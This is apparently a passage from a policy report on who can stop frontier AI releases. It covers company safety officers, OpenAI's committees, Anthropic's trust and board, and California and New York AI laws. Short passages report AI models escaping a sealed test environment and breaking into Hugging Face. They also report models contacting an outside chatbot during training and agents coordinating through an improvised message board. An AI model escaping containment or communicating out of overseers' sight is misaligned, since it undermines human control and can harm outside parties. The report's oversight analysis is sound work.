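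The vetoes may be weaker than they look. They apply to training, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports that the research heads and vice presidents in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case, and that the result counts in their performance reviews. They could end up reviewing a case for their own project. Since the July merger, a head of safety who vetoes a run may also be stopping the work of people further up the same chain of command.

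OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, extended reviews to a model's whole life, which the company divides into research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers evaluate both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

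Outsiders see little of the review OpenAI does before staff start using a model, though the risks rise sharply at that point. A research model works inside a sealed environment. Once staff use it for their jobs, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of real coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before a public release, the company runs more evaluations and publishes the results. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

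According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Because of the word "may", OpenAI can move a model from one stage to the next without the group's review. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the group has the final say if people disagree about publishing it.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give that order. In a September incident, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training was contacting an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

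Two days before the November document, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes protocols for settling disputes and publishing findings. Embedded assessors can learn things that aren't in safety reports, but their role in this pilot is to assess models, and OpenAI still makes the decisions.

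### Google DeepMind's review councils

Most developers with a safety framework promise some form of oversight, though the checks vary a great deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these frameworks, lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that developers intend to set up internal and external checks on whether they carry out their policies.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework has "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. In the February 2025 version, a model that reached one needed a response plan approved by a governance body. Google DeepMind gave three examples of such a body: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI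 that can match people at most mental tasks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before a model with a dangerous capability becomes generally available, and the "appropriate corporate governance function" must find that case adequate. A council that can approve plans has more power on paper than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But the framework does not specify which body must approve which decision, so outsiders cannot tell in advance whose refusal would stop a release.

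Google DeepMind has named some of the people involved, though not in its framework. In 2025 its co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility, co-chaired DeepMind's other council. All three were senior staff at the company whose models they reviewed.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft comes closest to describing a complete path to a decision. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send their assessments and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have brought the risk down to an acceptable level, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final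 decision. Microsoft does not name the officers in the framework, and a delegate could be someone more junior. Microsoft has also used a joint review board with OpenAI.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to "a leadership team". After the research or product team has assessed the remaining risk, the leaders can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards when a model crosses a critical threshold and later makes a "go/no-go" decision. Neither company identifies the leaders.

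xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It said it intended to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for one area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. That should limit diffusion of responsibility. But xAI described the owners' task as reducing risks. It did not say whether an owner could block a release, or who would decide if the owner objected.

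### A Chinese framework

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models routinely, but yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, deployment or both.

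A rule requiring suspension is firmer than Anthropic's current policy. But the Shanghai framework is a guide for developers in general, so it does not show who decides at DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese company.

The table compares how developers describe these decisions. The dates matter because companies often revise these documents. "Undisclosed" means the listed document does not give the information.

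| Developer and document | Who assesses the risk | Who recommends | Who decides | Is a person named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts | The same experts, with criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Title only |
| OpenAI, safeguards and release, April 2025 | Preparedness staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | No; press reports named a chair |
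| OpenAI, training runs, September 2026 | Training team, with a dissent report | Training team | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Titles only |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety and model teams | Undisclosed | "Appropriate corporate governance function" | Not in the framework; council chairs named elsewhere |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Evaluation staff | Staff, in a written case for deployment | Executive officers or their delegates | No |
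| Meta, February 2025 | Research or product teams and other reviewers | Undisclosed | "A leadership team" | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Model developers | Undisclosed | Senior leadership | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; risk owners planned | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | The developer using the guide | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Not applicable |

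### How outsiders rate these arrangements

Several groups grade AI companies on safety, including governance. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, three companies failed: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last, although the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI safety.

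In the institute's December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five were in the D range. The overall grade is a weak measure of a safety officer's power because it combines so many subjects. In the summer 2026 edition, for example, reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which are unrelated to who signs a Risk Report.

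SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management on how they identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. The governance part, which is closely related to named roles, covers whether each major risk has an owner, whether management has a risk committee and a procedure for go/no-go decisions, and whether an executive risk officer has enough resources. It also covers audit, board oversight, company culture and transparency. In July 2025 the overall scores were 35 percent for Anthropic, 33 percent for OpenAI, 22 percent for Meta, 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 18 percent for xAI.

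Researchers from the same organisation set out the method in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of the standards that the researchers drew from other safety-critical industries. The choice of standards is debatable because AI developers face less predictable hazards than many of those industries.

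More seriously, the ratings depend heavily on documents. A company can gain credit for an advisory committee whose advice its leaders ignore, or lose credit for a strong internal veto that it never wrote down. The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies and considers some of their behaviour, but neither rating can show how an executive responds when a safety officer says no. The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before OpenAI proposed vetoes over training runs.

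In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria for grading frameworks from A to F. The criteria include whether a framework would work and whether the company is likely to follow it. The paper suggests three ways to apply the rubric: surveys of experts, structured rounds of discussion in which experts revise their grades, and audits. Experts working from published texts would have to guess at a company's behaviour, but auditors with access to internal records could count how often its leaders had rejected advice.

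## What can boards and trusts stop?

A board of directors has powers that no safety officer holds. It can dismiss the chief executive, change the company's safety framework, or forbid a release that the chief executive has approved. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, also gives every director a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the job, while an officer has only the access that the company's rules and managers allow.

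Boards rarely use these powers against successful executives. Outside directors may hear about a model only after customers have started using it. At Anthropic, for example, the board ordinarily learns of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A director who objected then might be asking the company to withdraw a model it was already selling.

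Directors rely on executives for most of their information, so the right to inspect records is of little use if they don't know that a worrying record exists. Directors who do learn of a danger may still hesitate to act, because dismissing a chief executive can cost investors a great deal of money and drive away staff. OpenAI's directors faced both risks when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

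On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had unusually broad formal authority because a nonprofit controlled the company at the time and investors had no vote on who sat on its board.

The OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so. Altman then returned as chief executive. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

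The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, and a board with alarming test results to show might have kept more of their support. But the outcome does show how a board's legal power can fail even when no court overturns its decision. The directors were entitled to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff.

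In a 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave an example of how little the board could know, saying it had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review his own company's decisions.

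OpenAI changed both of these things in September. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major models, so the committee gets much of its information from the people whose work it reviews.

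If Altman approved a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee could now hold it back.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The committee's power gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and took a 26 percent stake.

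The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan, and they obtained promises from OpenAI in return for letting it through. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by nonprofit groups critical of the restructuring, counts 20 of them. Several bear directly on who can stop a release:

- The foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
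- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board but can observe meetings of the business's board. OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who would sit only on the foundation's board.
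- The business must give the foundation staff and resources free of charge.

The rule about the mission is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. What the rule covers depends on the meaning of "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. It also has not published the contract that gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions in this area. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had any right to review it.

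Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

OpenAI seems to have met the condition about a second separate director in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His arrival probably brought the committee to five members: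 Christiano, Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

OpenAI may face pressure to loosen these conditions if it sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was lowering the share price. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights over the business.

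### How the committee has used its power

In an interview that Fortune (2025) carried in November 2025, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". At the time, he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain, citing the transcript, reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information before the final review had also held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

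This is good evidence that a body outside OpenAI's management has slowed releases, but OpenAI has not said when or why the committee asked for the two delays. Management agreed to both, so they are little evidence of what would happen if it refused. The agreements let the committee require a halt, which is a stronger power than making the requests Kolter described.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had noticed in May that separate AI agents were communicating through an improvised message board, but had not understood what this meant. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack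 public.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not known what the committee had heard beforehand. A power to halt releases would not have helped much, because OpenAI had not released the models. Someone would have had to tell the directors about an odd message board and explain why it mattered. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Taylor testified at the same trial that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

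Without staff, the committee depends more on employees who are willing to speak up. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They said that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They are parties to the dispute, and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's position that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If the researchers are right, the committee has lost one of the few ways it can get information without going through management.

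### How the trust elects Anthropic's board

The main outside check on Anthropic is the LTBT's power to elect and remove four of the seven directors, which it holds through a special share. Anthropic described the arrangement in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on October 26 before listing its shares in November. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the five classes of shares divide money and votes.

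| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
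| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, but not the election of the trust's four. Issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose their share once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would gain influence as founders left.

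*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish among the seven founders. They are the two people known to have been Responsible Scaling Officer. As a founder, Kaplan, who probably still holds the post, has a say in electing three of the directors who oversee his work.

The trust has no general power to stop a release. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who thought the chief executive was being reckless would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. A new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could correct a bad policy, but it is a slow way to stop a model due out next week. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit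 requirement for executives to defer to the board on such a release.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can turn down profit for the sake of safety with less fear that investors will sue. But experts told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Its directors may put safety first, but they can also decide that a release will benefit humanity.

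The trust has more direct powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has a say over Risk Reports that lean heavily on competitors. *The Filing*, from thesythesis.ai, reports that under version 3.2 the trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trustees can therefore get technical advice from people whom management did not pick alone. These powers are less secure than the right to elect directors, because the board can rewrite the policy.

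*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice, loops presumes, is meant to let the trust act through its directors to prevent the transfer.

### An empty seat

The trust has already lost its board majority once. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up most of the board. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him when Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

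The seat was still empty in late October. Three of the six remaining directors came from the trust: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell. The others were chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who chaired the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter in force before the listing, loops found, the chief executive could ordinarily break a tie. For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on whether to release a model.

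The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. Perhaps they wanted to find the right person and didn't expect a conflict. But a board majority is most useful when a conflict arises without warning, and by then a search for a director would take too long.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. One way employees can become involved is through a vote on the "designated" director, one of the trust's four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to employees.

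The trust is therefore guaranteed a free choice for only three seats, the same number that the founders fill. If the two groups of directors disagreed about a release, the designated director would have the deciding vote, and employees might have chosen that director.

This has some merit, because trustees can make mistakes too, and employees know far more about the company's models than a new trustee from outside does. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same, particularly if a delay threatened the value of their shares.

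### The dispute over the trust's power

Critics doubted the trust's power well before Anthropic went public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also argued that OpenAI's crisis showed the danger of assuming that real power in an AI company matches "what's on paper".

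The details remained unclear for years. In June 2026, Fortune described an academic paper that argued a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper still rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. In October, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. loops wanted Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors.

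Anthropic has been open about having an override, but not about its exact terms. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the design was an experiment and that it wanted a way to correct mistakes. It planned to require larger supermajorities as the trust gained power. It also intended the trust to matter at "key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement described it as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance".

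Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a new and untested institution, but shareholders could also use an override meant for correcting mistakes to remove a trust that is doing its job. If ending the trust still takes a supermajority of shareholder votes, and the founders' new 50.1 percent share counts towards it, outside investors cannot end the trust without the founders' support. The trust would then be safer from those investors than before, but more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

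Much also depends on the trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Frazier called choosing five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

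Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. They are well placed to notice if executives are hiding something or ignoring their own rules, but they would probably need outside experts to tell them whether ambiguous test results meant that a model was safe.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

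Neither Google's parent company, Alphabet, nor Meta nor Microsoft is known to have a board committee with an express power to halt a model. Alphabet and Meta have board committees for audit and risk, which also deal with accounting and many other matters. Microsoft's board leaves oversight of responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee.

All three boards could still use their general powers to stop a release. At Alphabet and Meta, however, founders hold special shares that give them most of the votes, so directors who defied them could lose their seats at the next election. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are freer to oppose the chief executive.

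## Do American and Chinese laws require a named person?

AI companies created most of their safety roles voluntarily. SB 53, California's main law on severe risks from AI, requires large developers to publish how they govern those risks and to do what they have published, but it does not require them to appoint a safety officer. New York enacted a law in December 2025 that required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, then replaced it three months later. Chinese rules come closer to requiring a named individual, though they give that person little power over a release.

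### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

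California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. Two of them concern how the company makes decisions. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and describe its "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry out the framework. Neither provision mentions an officer, a committee or the board.

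A company could therefore comply with an officer who signs off on each release, a committee that advises the chief executive, or a chief executive who decides alone. It may even be able to comply without making clear who decides, because SB 53 does not specify how much detail a framework needs. Google DeepMind describes review by an "appropriate corporate governance function" without identifying the reviewer.

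The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own practices because they have much of the relevant technical expertise, but gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it begins to implement the law.

### How a voluntary role becomes enforceable

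Once a company writes a role into its framework, it must comply with what the framework says about that role. If a framework requires a safety officer to approve every release and the chief executive launches a model without asking, the company has violated its framework, even though the law did not require the framework to include an officer. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

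The state can also enforce a ban on misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and a large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. If a company tells the public that an officer approves every release while executives routinely bypass that officer, the claim itself can be a violation.

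This second route matters because some companies keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents they publish for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, assigns responsibility to subsidiaries and gives little detail on individual roles. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for the California law, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be part of the framework it must follow. But a false public statement by Anthropic about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be unlawful.

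Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If executives honestly misread the framework, the company might avoid a penalty for its statements but still face one for violating the framework.

These duties hold a company only to what its own framework says. If the framework gives an officer the right to advise, the company must hear the advice but can ignore it. The company can also remove the role, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

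SB 53's penalties apply to the company, not to an officer who approves a dangerous model, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. For any company large enough to face them, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue. A company could be fined for several violations, and the publicity might hurt it more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to stop a valuable launch.

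Legislators had considered stronger measures. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Such an auditor could have asked for proof that the officer had approved each release. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

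### Reports to officers and directors

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to its full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must let these employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. It must update the person who made the report every month.

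At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that report. "Officers" here means corporate officers such as the chief executive, and a title like Responsible Scaling Officer does not by itself make someone a corporate officer.

Anthropic already promises its board a quarterly update on suspected breaches of its policy. SB 53 requires a similar flow of information at all large frontier developers. These updates could help part-time directors, but a quarterly report may arrive well after the release it concerns.

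Safety officers usually meet the definition of a covered employee, so the employee protections apply to them too. An officer who is dismissed after telling the chief executive that a release broke the company's framework can sue. If the officer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the officer anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. Unlike Anthropic's own ban on retaliation, a legal claim does not depend on the company to enforce it.

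The act gives less protection to an officer who objects before a release. It protects reports that a developer "has violated" the law, so a warning about a future breach would probably be protected only if it concerned a specific and substantial danger to the public. An objection that the benefits of a release don't justify its risks may not be protected at all. Even a successful lawsuit would not give the officer a veto over the release.

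LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls employee reports critical to overseeing frameworks, because a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks California law. It points out that the protections cover only people whose employment contracts are under California law, which could exclude safety staff in a London office. Late amendments also removed contractors from the protections.

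### The officer in the vetoed bill

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for making sure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol, and for monitoring and reporting on how the company carried it out.

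The bill would also have required an outside auditor to assess the company's internal controls each year, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The word "empowerment" meant the auditor would have had to check whether the people responsible had any authority. A company that gave the job to someone senior but ignored their objections might have received a critical report, and it would have had to publish a redacted copy.

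The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. In it, the company would have had to assess the harms its model could cause and the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had checked compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed. That would have made it harder to sign without reading the evidence. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required the executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

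SB 1047 would still not have given the designated staff a veto over a release, but it would have forbidden a developer to make a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An officer arguing with the chief executive could therefore have said that a release was illegal because it was too dangerous. SB 53 has no equivalent ban, so the officer usually has to find a rule in the company's own framework.

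### New York's short-lived requirement

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put a "safety and security protocol" in place before deploying a frontier model. It defined such a protocol as one that, among other things, would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", which made the designation compulsory.

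The public might not have learned who these people were, because developers had to publish their protocols but could redact information to protect employees' privacy. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a fuller version. A company could perhaps also have designated people by job title rather than by name.

The December text also banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul had already agreed on changes with legislators when she signed it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

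Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's, effective January 1, 2027. Developers no longer have to designate senior personnel and must instead describe their internal governance practices. Hochul's quoted objection was not aimed at the designation duty, which may simply have disappeared when legislators adopted California's wording.

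New York's framework requirements are worded slightly more demandingly than California's, although *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York regulator would therefore have a somewhat better argument that a framework should identify who reviews a release.

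Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring a responsible executive, since a company can keep that role while its tests change.

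| Law | Status | Whom must the company identify? | Must an executive sign a statement of compliance? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Yes, every year | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 percent, for violations causing harm or an imminent threat |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody | No | $1 million per violation |
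| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Three contacts for the regulator | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Three contacts in New York

The amended RAISE Act does require names. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the name and contact details of a first, second and third contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

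A contact has a much smaller job than a safety officer. The law makes the point of contact responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other government bodies. It does not require this person to be senior, see the test results or take part in the decision to release a model, so a company could name a lawyer who learns of each release only when it is announced. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, without the contact details.

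The contacts could still be useful after an accident, when a regulator might otherwise lose days finding someone who will answer questions. The regulator may first ask who approved the model, and the contact has to receive that question but might not know the answer.

### Could a regulator add an officer?

The New York office can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report who approves each release, and who can overrule that person, would fit this power fairly well because the developer would be disclosing an arrangement it already has.

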